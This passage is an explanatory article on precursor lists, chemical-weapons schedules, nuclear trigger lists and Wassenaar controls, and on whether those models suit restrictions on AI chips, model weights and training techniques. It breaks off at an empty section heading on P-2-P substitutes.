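# Precursor lists and trigger lists as models for restricting AI chips, model weights and training techniques

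## What upstream control lists are, and where the three models came from

Governments regulate some dangerous products by regulating what goes into them. Thiodiglycol, an industrial chemical, is a precursor, or starting material, of mustard gas. Between April 1984 and August 1988, a Dutch businessman, Frans van Anraat, bought more than 1,100 metric tons of it in the United States and Japan and supplied it to the Iraqi government, according to the European Court of Human Rights in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010). Iraqi forces used mustard gas and other chemical weapons against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. One attack, on the town of Halabja in March 1988, killed thousands of civilians. A Dutch appeal court found that from 1985 the regime depended completely on van Anraat for thiodiglycol. According to the Taipei Times (2005), he admitted the sales at his trial but said he had thought the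 chemical was for the textile industry.

The courts convicted Van Anraat of complicity in war crimes. The appeal court sentenced him to seventeen years, and the Dutch Supreme Court reduced the sentence by six months in 2009, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. By then more than twenty years had passed since the shipments. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies much earlier, when chemicals are produced and sold. Thiodiglycol is on the second of its three schedules, so member states must declare each year any production above a set quantity and may not sell the chemical to states outside the treaty, whatever the buyer says it is for.

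### Terms

An upstream control is a legal restriction on an input to a harmful product or use, rather than on the product or use itself. It usually relies on a control list, an official list of items whose sale, export or possession requires a licence, a declaration or a notification. A licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction or class of transactions, often with conditions. A declaration is a company's or state's report to an authority on what it has made, used or traded. A notification is notice to another government that a shipment is on its way.

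Officials deciding on a licence consider the item, its end use (what the buyer will do with it) and its end user (the person or body that will finally hold it). Both end use and end user were central to Van Anraat's case. He claimed the end use was textiles, and the end user was the Iraqi state, but prosecutors said the goods had travelled through Italy, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Singapore under labels such as "flame retardants". Regulators use the term diversion when a lawfully traded item passes to a prohibited user or use.

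Most items on control lists are dual-use, meaning they have lawful civilian uses as well as harmful or military ones. The term's meaning varies slightly between fields. EU law applies it to civilian goods, software and technology that can also serve military purposes, while nuclear suppliers apply it to items with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. A pressure vessel for a civilian power reactor is therefore not dual-use in the nuclear suppliers' sense, because it has no use outside the nuclear industry.

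### Chemicals: two treaties

Two older conventions, of 1961 and 1971, cover narcotic and psychotropic drugs themselves. By the 1980s governments also wanted to control the chemicals that drug makers buy, so they included precursor rules in the United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances. A conference in Vienna adopted the convention in December 1988, and it came into force on 11 November 1990 (United Nations, 1988). Article 12 requires parties to monitor the manufacture and distribution of listed chemicals at home and the trade in them abroad, seize consignments meant for illicit use, and notify an importing country before a shipment leaves if that country has asked for notice. Article 13, which covers equipment, is much looser and leaves each party to decide which measures are appropriate.

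Table I and Table II, the lists attached to article 12, together held 51 chemicals at the end of 2024, according to the International Narcotics Control Board's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025). The Board is the treaty's monitoring body. The World Health Organization nominates three of its thirteen members and governments nominate the other ten, and the Board says they all serve in a personal capacity. The Board recommends changes to the tables, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of member states, votes on them. In March 2024 the Commission added 18 chemicals to Table I. Two were precursors of fentanyl, 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone. The other 16 were designer precursors, close relatives of already listed chemicals that manufacturers make to stay outside the list. The additions took effect on 3 December 2024, 180 days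 after the UN Secretary-General communicated them to governments.

Adherence to the convention is close to universal, with 191 states and the European Union having joined by November 2024. The convention requires each party to control what is listed in the tables, which it does by passing national legislation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. Unlike article 12 of the drug convention, it both bans the finished product and controls the inputs. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) set out in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a comparison of security agreements. To check compliance, the treaty's drafters sorted toxic chemicals and their precursors into three schedules. Roughly, Schedule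 1 chemicals have few uses apart from weapons, while Schedule 3 chemicals have large commercial uses.

States report on these chemicals every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Each government declares what its relevant plants did in the past year and what it expects them to do in the next, as the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows. The OPCW can send inspectors for routine visits or to investigate an alleged violation. The drug convention has no inspectorate, and the Narcotics Control Board relies mainly on what governments report.

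### Nuclear equipment: a treaty phrase and two supplier groups

The nuclear lists began with an undefined phrase in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force on 5 March 1970. Article III.2, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), covers two kinds of export to states without nuclear weapons: nuclear material, and equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, which in essence means plutonium and enriched uranium. Parties may supply these only if the nuclear material concerned comes under safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that it stays in peaceful use.

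An exporter reading that article could not tell which pumps, vessels or tubes it covered. In 1971 the main supplier states began to meet under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor. The Zangger Committee set out to define the phrase and to agree conditions of export "on a basis of fair commercial competition". Agreed conditions mattered because a supplier that read the treaty strictly could lose orders to one that read it loosely. The members decided that the committee was informal and its decisions would not be legally binding.

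They produced a list of items and three conditions for supplying them. The buyer's government must give an assurance that it will not use the item for a nuclear explosive, IAEA safeguards must apply, and the buyer must impose the same conditions if it resells the item. The document became known as the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers the demand for safeguards. The Zangger Committee now has 39 members, including all five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. The IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025) contains the current version of its list.

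On 18 May 1974 India, which was not a party to the NPT, tested a nuclear device that it described as a peaceful explosion. It had drawn on technology from Canada and the United States, including a Canadian research reactor that came with no safeguards, in part because Canada and India had agreed the transfer before the IAEA existed. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, the United States did not ask the Zangger Committee to do more because the committee's work was tied to the NPT. France, an important exporter, had not joined the treaty and would not accept an export policy linked to it. Henry Kissinger and his planning staff discussed a new forum in July 1974. The United States then invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany, and the seven met in London in 1975.

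This was the beginning of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its members took over the Zangger trigger list and set out the conditions of supply in more detail, and the IAEA published the result in 1978 as a circular on behalf of fifteen governments. The members had failed to agree on whether a buyer should have to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities or only on what it imported. France refused the wider condition, and the group stopped meeting. It started meeting again in 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, and in 1992 the members adopted the wider condition. In the same year they added a second list, of dual-use items, because Iraq had been buying equipment that was not on the trigger list and using it to build equipment that was.

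The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 participating governments. China joined in 2004, but India, whose nuclear test prompted the group's creation, is still not a member. The group has no treaty, secretariat or general budget, and it decides by consensus. It does not approve or refuse individual exports. The group's own history, which the IAEA circulated as a *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), states that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each government applies them through its own legislation.

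### Arms and dual-use technology: from CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on strategic goods for the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). After the bloc collapsed, the 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close CoCom, and it ended on 31 March 1994. The members had no successor ready, so they kept using the CoCom lists as a basis for national controls, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

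CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is named after the Dutch town where some of the talks took place. Governments adopted its founding document, the *Initial Elements*, in July 1996. The arrangement's stated purpose is to promote transparency and responsibility in transfers of conventional arms and dual-use goods, so as to prevent "destabilising accumulations". CoCom existed to keep goods from a known set of adversaries, whereas the Wassenaar Arrangement is by its own terms not directed against any state or group of states, and Russia was a member from the start. The members also gave up the power to veto one another's exports. Each country decides on its own exports, a principle that the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* calls "national discretion" and that the CoCom states had already adopted in January 1994.

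The Wassenaar Arrangement had 33 founding states and now has 42 members, according to the head of its secretariat, Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*. India has joined, but China and Israel have not. The members keep a Munitions List, with 22 categories of items designed for military use, and a List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies. They revise both every year by consensus.

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement made two additions to their dual-use list to cover commercial spyware. They were responding to evidence that emerged after the Arab Spring, when journalists and campaigners showed that companies such as Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team were supplying surveillance tools that governments used against their own citizens. One addition covers systems for surveillance of internet traffic. The other covers items related to intrusion software, which Wassenaar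 defines as software designed to evade monitoring or protective measures and to extract data or alter how a program runs. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, calls this the first international effort to regulate such technology directly.

### What binds an exporter

Exporters must obey national law in every one of these cases, but their governments did not always have a choice about that law. A party to the drug convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention must control the listed chemicals or be in breach of a treaty. A government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement has made only a political commitment. The nuclear case is mixed because NPT parties have a binding duty under article III.2, and only the detailed reading of that duty is voluntary. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has also required all states to have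 effective domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Entries can be quick or slow to reach national law. The EU adopted the 2013 spyware entries relatively quickly, while the United States adopted them only in 2021, after the members had amended the text. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) uses letters in the margin to show where entries came from: C for the Chemical Weapons Convention, T for the nuclear trigger list, N for the nuclear dual-use list, W for Wassenaar, and A for the Australia Group, a voluntary body that covers chemical and biological items.

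Governments can also control items that a supplier group has not agreed to list. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that Russia vetoed several proposed additions to the Wassenaar lists, and that a growing number of states and the EU then adopted controls on those items anyway. AI hardware has begun to enter EU law through the same process. In September 2026 the European Commission updated the EU's dual-use list to reflect the supplier groups' 2025 decisions and further commitments that member states had accepted within Wassenaar. The additions include some advanced computing chips and some chipmaking equipment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

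### How an AI model comes to exist

An AI chip is a processor that carries out very large numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. The most common kind developed from graphics cards made for video games. Developers install thousands of these chips in data centres and link them with fast cables so the chips can work together on a single job.

The largest such job is a training run. A language model starts out as billions of numbers with random values. During the run, the chips take a passage of text, compute the model's prediction for each next word, measure the error, and adjust every number slightly to reduce it. They repeat this across trillions of words. In later stages, developers train the model on examples of good answers, or set it tasks and reinforce the attempts that score well.

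As a rule of thumb, training a model with *N* adjustable numbers on *D* tokens (words or pieces of words) takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations. With 100 billion adjustable numbers and 10 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second might sustain 40 per cent of that in practice, and at that rate the training would take about 475 years. Ten thousand such chips would need between two and three weeks, if they could share the work without further loss of speed.

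The model weights are the values of these numbers when training ends. They are what the developer has paid for, and they are stored in a file. At two bytes per number, the 100 billion weights in the example take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can run a copy of the model on a handful of chips, although training took thousands. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight.

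A training technique is a method for carrying out a training run. It can cover how to arrange the calculations inside the model, which data to use and in what order, how to adjust the weights, and how to score the model's attempts at a task. Engineers record techniques in papers and code, but a good deal of what they know about them is unwritten. A better technique can let a developer train an equally capable model on fewer chips, so chips and techniques are to some extent substitutes.

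A developer combines chips, data and techniques in a training run to produce weights. Every later step uses those weights, and a working system also needs more chips. Chips are shipped in crates that customs officers can open, but weights can cross a border as a download and techniques can cross in a conversation. Export control specialists call movements of these last two kinds intangible transfers.

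### Four ways to define a listed item

A control list has to describe each item so that an exporter can tell whether a product is covered. The four main ways to do this are to name the item, state the purpose its maker designed it for, set a performance level, or describe what the item does. Some entries combine these methods. For example, the entry for reactor pressure vessels in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's export regulations, *Appendix A to Part 110*, is based on design purpose but also requires that the vessel can withstand the reactor's operating pressure. The performance example in the table is total processing performance, the measure used in US chip rules, which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

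| Way of defining the item | What decides whether a product falls under the entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By name | Its chemical identity | 4-piperidone, in Table I of the 1988 drug convention |
| By design purpose | What its maker designed or prepared it for | Pressure vessels "especially designed or prepared" to hold the core of a nuclear reactor, on the nuclear trigger lists |
| By performance | A measurable figure, compared with a threshold | AI chips at or above a set total processing performance, in US export rules |
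| By function | What it does when someone uses it | Items related to intrusion software, on the Wassenaar dual-use list |

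## The argument for controlling AI inputs the way weapons inputs are controlled

Listing an item helps only if people cannot easily make the harmful product without it, however well officials define the item. Several authors believe that AI chips meet this condition. They want governments to control the chips much as governments control fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium in nuclear weapons) and the precursors of chemical weapons.

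### How proponents make the comparison

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the analogy. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They credit export controls with helping to keep catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare, and they want states to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Both are intricate and expensive to manufacture. The amount of fissile material influences a weapon's yield, and the amount of computing power, or compute, largely determines what a model can do. The paper cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute that goes into a model and its scores on standard benchmarks, and says the relationship has held across fifteen orders of magnitude.

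Hendrycks and his co-authors compare model weights and training techniques with sensitive information such as weapon designs, rather than with precursors. Governments protect such information through vetting and security clearances, and nobody can recall it once it is published. The co-authors worry mainly about "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They consider it implausible to keep weights safe from a superpower's spies, and they hope that China, like the United States, will come to want to track closely where AI chips are. As a precedent, they cite the American programme that helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse.

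Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees the American chip controls of October 2022 as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime". He would build on them with an agreement to sell the most advanced chips only to countries that accept safeguards. His best evidence is how few suppliers and chips would need to be controlled. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. The most advanced AI chips are also fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so controlling them could leave almost all of the chip trade unrestricted. Belfield presents the AI chip supply chain as more concentrated than the one for fissile material, but his figures do not quite establish this because they cover makers of dual-use equipment such as machine tools, not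 producers of plutonium or enriched uranium.

Wasil and colleagues focus more on institutions than on chips. In their five case studies, inspections were vital to the IAEA and the OPCW. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, a party to it, ran a secret biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees until defectors exposed it. The study concludes that an AI agreement would need strong ways to check compliance. It does not settle whether AI has an input that inspectors could usefully count.

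### Five premises

These arguments rely on five premises, some of which their authors leave unstated:

1. The harmful product needs the input.
2. The input is scarce and traceable, and few producers make it.
3. Governments can tell lawful users from unlawful ones at a bearable cost.
4. No ready substitute exists.
5. States agree on which end use to prohibit.

A control can stay in place when one of its premises fails, though it will work less well. For example, ephedrine, an ingredient of some medicines and a precursor of methamphetamine, remains on Table I of the 1988 drug convention even though methamphetamine makers have found substitutes for it. The table below applies the premises to ephedrine, fissile material, exploit code (software that uses a flaw in another program to break into a system) and the three AI inputs. "Partly" means the premise holds for some suppliers, users or uses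 and fails for others.

| Item | 1. Product needs it | 2. Scarce, traceable, few producers | 3. Lawful users distinguishable | 4. No ready substitute | 5. Agreed prohibited use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes: no nuclear weapon works without it | Yes: few plants produce it, and inspectors can measure it | Partly: power reactors do not need bomb-grade material, but some plants could supply both | Yes: only other fissile material will do | Partly: the NPT forbids weapons to all its parties but five, and a few states are outside it |
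| Ephedrine | Yes: makers need a precursor and use it up with each batch | Partly: bulk producers are few, but medicines containing it are widespread | Partly: officials can compare large orders with medical need, but small purchases look alike | No: makers have switched to other precursors | Yes: nearly all states have joined the drug treaties |
| Exploit code | Partly: many intruders use stolen passwords instead | No: skilled people anywhere can write it, and anyone can copy it | No: security testers and criminals use the same code | No: most systems have other flaws | Partly: states outlaw criminal hacking but hack one another |
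| AI chips | Partly: training a leading model takes thousands, but running one takes a handful | Yes: few firms make the best ones, and they are physical goods, though smugglers do move them | Partly: a very large order stands out, but its size does not reveal its purpose | Partly: older chips, Chinese chips and better techniques can replace some | No, except for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons: other military uses are in dispute |
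| Model weights | Yes: nobody can run a model without them | Partly: few developers can produce leading ones, but copying a file costs almost nothing | Partly: a developer that keeps them can screen customers, but one that publishes them cannot | Partly: published models can replace secret ones for many purposes | No, with the same exception: a general-purpose model has no single end use |
| Training techniques | Partly: every training run needs some, but seldom one in particular | No: they are in papers, code and people's memories | No: the same methods train harmless and harmful models | No: another method or more chips will often do | No, with the same exception: a technique is a further step away from any use |

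The correlation that Hendrycks and his co-authors cite supports the first premise less firmly than it seems to. If the figure is a correlation coefficient of 0.95, compute accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in scores (0.95² ≈ 0.90) among the models compared. If those models range from very small to very large, two that used the same amount of compute can still score quite differently. Newer models also tend to have both more compute and better techniques, so some of the improvement in scores comes from the techniques. A regulator would in any case need to know how much compute a particular dangerous ability takes, which the correlation doesn't show and which falls as techniques improve. Belfield concedes that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or developers found good ways to train a model across scattered sites.

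Chips also differ from uranium and ephedrine because they can be reused to train one model after another. This makes them more like the machines that enrich uranium. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date within years or even months, so a country that loses access soon falls behind. This is persuasive about a developer trying to keep up with the leaders, but less so about a group that wants a single dangerous model and can wait for it.

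The main published case against the analogy is *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, June 2025). Horowitz and Kahn argue that the value of a nuclear weapon is binary, because even one old, crude bomb changes a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If they are right, suppliers succeed fully when they keep a state from its first bomb, but only slow an AI developer down when they halve its stock of chips. Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception, that a superintelligent system might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but they call that prospect unproven. Proponents of the analogy such as Hendrycks start from that prospect, and much of the disagreement about the analogy is over whether to accept it.

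In AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn accept that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. They think this concentration is temporary, and they point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. A year earlier, Belfield had judged that smuggling was small and that China was years, if not decades, from making such chips itself. Even a temporary advantage can be worth using, and Horowitz and Kahn themselves say that export controls gain time and that the policy question is how to use it.

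Company leaders have argued over a cruder version of this in public. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the comparison "lunacy" and said that China already had abundant compute, as NDTV reported. He also rejected the comparison with enriched uranium because, he said, China would eventually make such chips itself, according to the Ukrainian outlet dev.ua. Both men have a financial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them. Amodei's version also skips a step by likening an input to a finished weapon. Huang disputes the fourth premise, and how strong his objection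 is depends on how soon and how well Chinese firms can match the chips they cannot buy.

Nuclear technology has its clearest advantage over AI on the third premise. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that a sharp line separates civil from military nuclear programmes and that AI has no equivalent. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from spent fuel, and the United States has nuclear arrangements with nearly 50 countries on that understanding. The article goes too far in saying that these two processes have no peaceful purpose, since France separates plutonium for reactor fuel. Still, an inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, while no comparable measurement of a data centre would reveal what its owner intends to do with a model. *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from the Centre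 for Future Generations dated about mid-2024, reports that several American universities have between 100 and 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for research. It suggests that treating every such chip as a security concern may be an overreaction, and it favours monitoring large accumulations and what their owners do with them. The technology for that kind of monitoring was not yet available in existing chips.

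### How a ban supports a list

The fifth premise is less technical than the others, and proponents of the analogy say less about it. The lists for drugs and chemical weapons each support a ban that would exist without them. The drug conventions of 1961 and 1971 limit the drugs themselves to medical and scientific use, and the tables in the 1988 convention cover chemicals that help people evade that limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains both the ban and the lists, and its drafters deliberately kept them separate.

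The convention does not define a chemical weapon as a particular substance. Article II, which the OPCW publishes, covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and only as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. It permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful purposes, such as industry, agriculture, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
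- military purposes that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under it, a drum of thiodiglycol in an ink factory is an industrial chemical, but it becomes a chemical weapon if its owner means to turn it into mustard gas. Van Anraat's shipments to Iraq would have met the definition however they were labelled. Because intent is hard to observe, the condition about quantity, which the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the principle of consistency, matters in practice. A company that stores far more of a chemical than its business could use gives inspectors a reason to ask questions.

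Chlorine is the usual example. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 post on a disarmament blog, puts world production and trade at more than 55 million tonnes a year. The convention's negotiators left chlorine off all three schedules because no inspection system could cope with such volumes and because they did not expect anyone to use it as a weapon again after the First World War. In 2018 the OPCW was investigating whether attackers had used it in the Syrian town of Douma. Such an attack would be illegal even though chlorine is not on the schedules. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They identify the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection, so inspectors may miss a chemical that the drafters missed.

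The ban also gives governments a standard for deciding what to list. Under the annex, they must consider whether a chemical poses a risk to the convention's object and purpose. The risk should be "high" for Schedule 1 and "significant" for Schedule 2, and they weigh it against the chemical's lawful uses. Without a ban, members of a supplier group have to argue about the purpose of the control each time they argue about an item.

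States that agree to prohibit a purpose may still not respect the prohibition. According to The Trench, Russia tends to stress the schedules over the general purpose criterion, including in its position on chlorine. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013, and Wasil and his co-authors note that the OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's rights until 2021. But the other members could at least say which rule Syria had broken.

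### What states have and have not agreed about AI

No comparable rule exists for AI. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI reported in 2026 that, after years of discussion, states have not codified which military and security uses of AI pose overriding risks and might warrant especially strict export controls. They also have not settled when to treat a model like any other dual-use software. His examples of unresolved cases include autonomous weapons and software that helps select targets, such as Israel's Lavender system. Most governments would agree to the goal of preventing AI misuse, but they disagree about whether a given army's targeting software counts as misuse.

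Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are an important exception. Many states have catch-all controls, which require a licence even for unlisted items if they are destined for a prohibited end use. According to Brockmann, existing controls already cover an AI model destined for such a weapons programme and give licensing officers clear grounds for refusal. Ministers at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul also linked AI's potential to help produce these weapons to the existing treaties. Catch-all controls thus cover some of the harms that proponents of the analogy fear most. They are less useful for ordinary sales of chips or general-purpose models, because these products have thousands of possible uses and an officer needs some evidence of a prohibited one.

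In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations found no multilateral consensus that advanced AI was a dual-use technology. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked by President Trump, used the term for large general-purpose models, but the EU's AI Act did not. The EU has since added some advanced chips to its dual-use list, which has narrowed the disagreement over hardware. Even when governments list the same chip, they must still decide which uses they should refuse to license.

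The missing rule could start with a narrow case. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist, and they cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. Such a rule might attract wide support, since few governments want terrorists to have that kind of help. States could then use a list of model weights to enforce it. The rule would do less to support chip controls, whose main aim, according to Belfield, is currently to limit the ability of adversaries, particularly China, to buy or build high-end chips for data centres. China would have to be a party to any AI agreement on the scale of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it is unlikely to accept a definition of the unlawful end user that includes itself.

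### Controls without a ban

Defenders of AI controls can reply that governments often restrict goods without banning their use. The Wassenaar lists cover tanks, missiles, lasers and radio equipment, all of which states may lawfully own and use. Members of the arrangement only had to agree that some accumulations of these goods would be dangerous, and they left each government to decide which ones.

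The drawback is inconsistency. A Wassenaar member can license a sale that another member has refused without breaking any rule, so the refused buyer can try elsewhere, whereas a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention that knowingly licensed precursors for another country's nerve agent would breach the treaty, whatever its foreign policy. A government can also change its policy. In January 2026 the United States, which had done most to restrict chip sales to China, moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors there, Bloomberg reported. Russia's vetoes also make the lists difficult to revise, and the other members have no formal procedure for expelling it, according to Wasil and colleagues.

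Inconsistency should be less of a problem for chips than for most goods while production remains so concentrated. According to Belfield, the five governments whose cooperation matters most are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They can coordinate without a treaty. Weights and techniques come from developers in many more places, including China, so controlling them would require many more governments to make similar decisions.

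The nuclear lists are an intermediate case, because the NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a device before 1967, and forbids all its other parties to acquire nuclear weapons. Chip controls resemble this arrangement more than the Chemical Weapons Convention, since they depend heavily on the buyer's country. Belfield expects his proposed agreement to attract a long-standing criticism of the NPT, that it unfairly divides states into those that may hold a dangerous capability and those that may not. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that might resent it.

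The two divisions came about differently, however. States without nuclear weapons joined the NPT by choice, and in return the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Wasil and his co-authors identify such benefits as an incentive for states to join agreements of this kind and stay in them. The countries that American chip rules restrict never agreed to the rules and received no such promise. Belfield's proposal would at least offer them terms on which they could buy chips.

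## Lists of named chemicals, and the substitutes made to avoid them

Naming an item is the simplest way to define it. A customs laboratory can test a sample to determine whether a chemical is listed, without asking what its owner meant to do with it. But chemists can usually make the same drug from more than one starting material, including some unlisted ones.

### How a chemical reaches the drug tables

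Under article 12 of the 1988 drug convention, any party, or the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), may notify the UN Secretary-General that a chemical may belong on Table I or Table II. For the chemical to qualify, the INCB must find that illicit drug makers use it frequently and that the drugs they make cause health or social problems serious enough to warrant international action. The INCB also considers how widely industry uses the chemical and how easily industry and illicit drug makers could each switch to an alternative. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs treats the INCB's findings as decisive on scientific matters but decides for itself whether to list the chemical, by a two-thirds majority of its 53 members. The decision takes full effect 180 days after the Secretary-General communicates it.

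The most recent round of listings took a little over a year. The INCB sent the Commission its assessment of P-2-P methyl glycidic acid, a precursor of amphetamine and methamphetamine, on 23 November 2023 (INCB, 2023). The Commission voted on 19 March 2024, and the listing took effect on 3 December. But the INCB had been publishing information about the chemical and its relatives since 2013, about eleven years before the control took effect. Customs codes take longer. The INCB has asked the World Customs Organization to give each newly listed chemical its own code, but the next edition of the code system is not due until 2028. Until then, governments can adopt interim codes voluntarily.

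The frequency test explains some of the delay, because a chemical cannot pass until drug makers are already using it. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) also depends on governments to notice such use. By November 2024, according to the INCB, 115 governments had returned the annual form for 2023, but only 52 had reported seizures of unlisted chemicals and only 33 had described how traffickers obtained their chemicals or made their drugs.

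Table I consists mostly of chemicals that drug makers turn into the drug itself, and Table II mostly of common solvents and acids, such as acetone and sulphuric acid. The treaty imposes similar duties for both tables, but it entitles importing governments to advance notice of shipments only for Table I. According to the United Nations, governments used such notices in March 2025 to stop 3 tonnes of a fentanyl precursor that the Commission had listed only the previous December.

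The convention exempts medicines that contain a listed chemical, so an illicit drug maker can sometimes avoid the list without finding a substitute. In 2023 police in four European countries broke up a group that had made at least 4.7 tonnes of methamphetamine. The group got its ephedrine and pseudoephedrine through a Romanian company, in tablets whose manufacturer had made the chemicals easy to extract. Governments worldwide reported seizing nearly 1.8 tonnes of pseudoephedrine medicines that year, more than four times the 2018 figure. The INCB wants governments to control these medicines as they control the chemicals themselves.

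### The three schedules for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets more finely graded obligations than the drug tables do, and it ties them to quantities. The thresholds below come from the treaty's Verification Annex and apply per site, per year.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Sarin, VX, sulphur mustard, ricin | Thiodiglycol | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, triethanolamine |
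| Lawful use | Very little: research, medicine and testing of protective equipment | Some, in moderate quantities | Large-scale industry |
| Declaration | Generally above 100 grams | Above 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above 30 tonnes |
| Routine inspection | Every declared site | Above ten times the declaration threshold | Above 200 tonnes |
| Sale outside the treaty | Banned | Banned | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the end use |

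A country may hold no more than 1 tonne in total of Schedule 1 chemicals, which have almost no civilian market. For the other scheduled chemicals, the treaty mostly requires companies to report their activities.

The ranking reflects lawful use at least as much as danger. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, yet the drafters put it on Schedule 3 because plastics manufacturers use it in very large quantities. Ranking chemicals by danger alone would have put much of the plastics industry under the rules for nerve agents. Thiodiglycol has a declaration threshold of 1 tonne, so a supplier like van Anraat, who sold hundreds of tonnes to Iraq, would have to declare it, but a laboratory would not.

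The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers plants that make chemicals it does not list. A plant that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals must generally be declared and may be inspected. Inspectors can therefore check factories that have the equipment to switch to a scheduled chemical, whatever those factories currently produce.

Even so, the schedules had a serious gap until recently. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Soviet-developed Novichok nerve agent. A discarded bottle of the agent killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, that July. The attack was unlawful under the general purpose criterion, but Novichok agents were on none of the schedules, so no state had to declare them, although a Russian chemist had revealed the programme's existence in the early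 1990s.

In November 2019 the treaty's members added four entries to Schedule 1, effective June 2020. Three cover Novichok agents and the fourth covers carbamates, a different group of nerve agents. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two of the entries, and Russia, which denies any part in the Salisbury attack, proposed the other two. These were the first additions since the treaty came into force in 1997, and it took a murder attempt with worldwide publicity to prompt them. This suggests that the treaty's members are even slower to revise a list than the drug Commission.

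### Successive replacements for P-2-P

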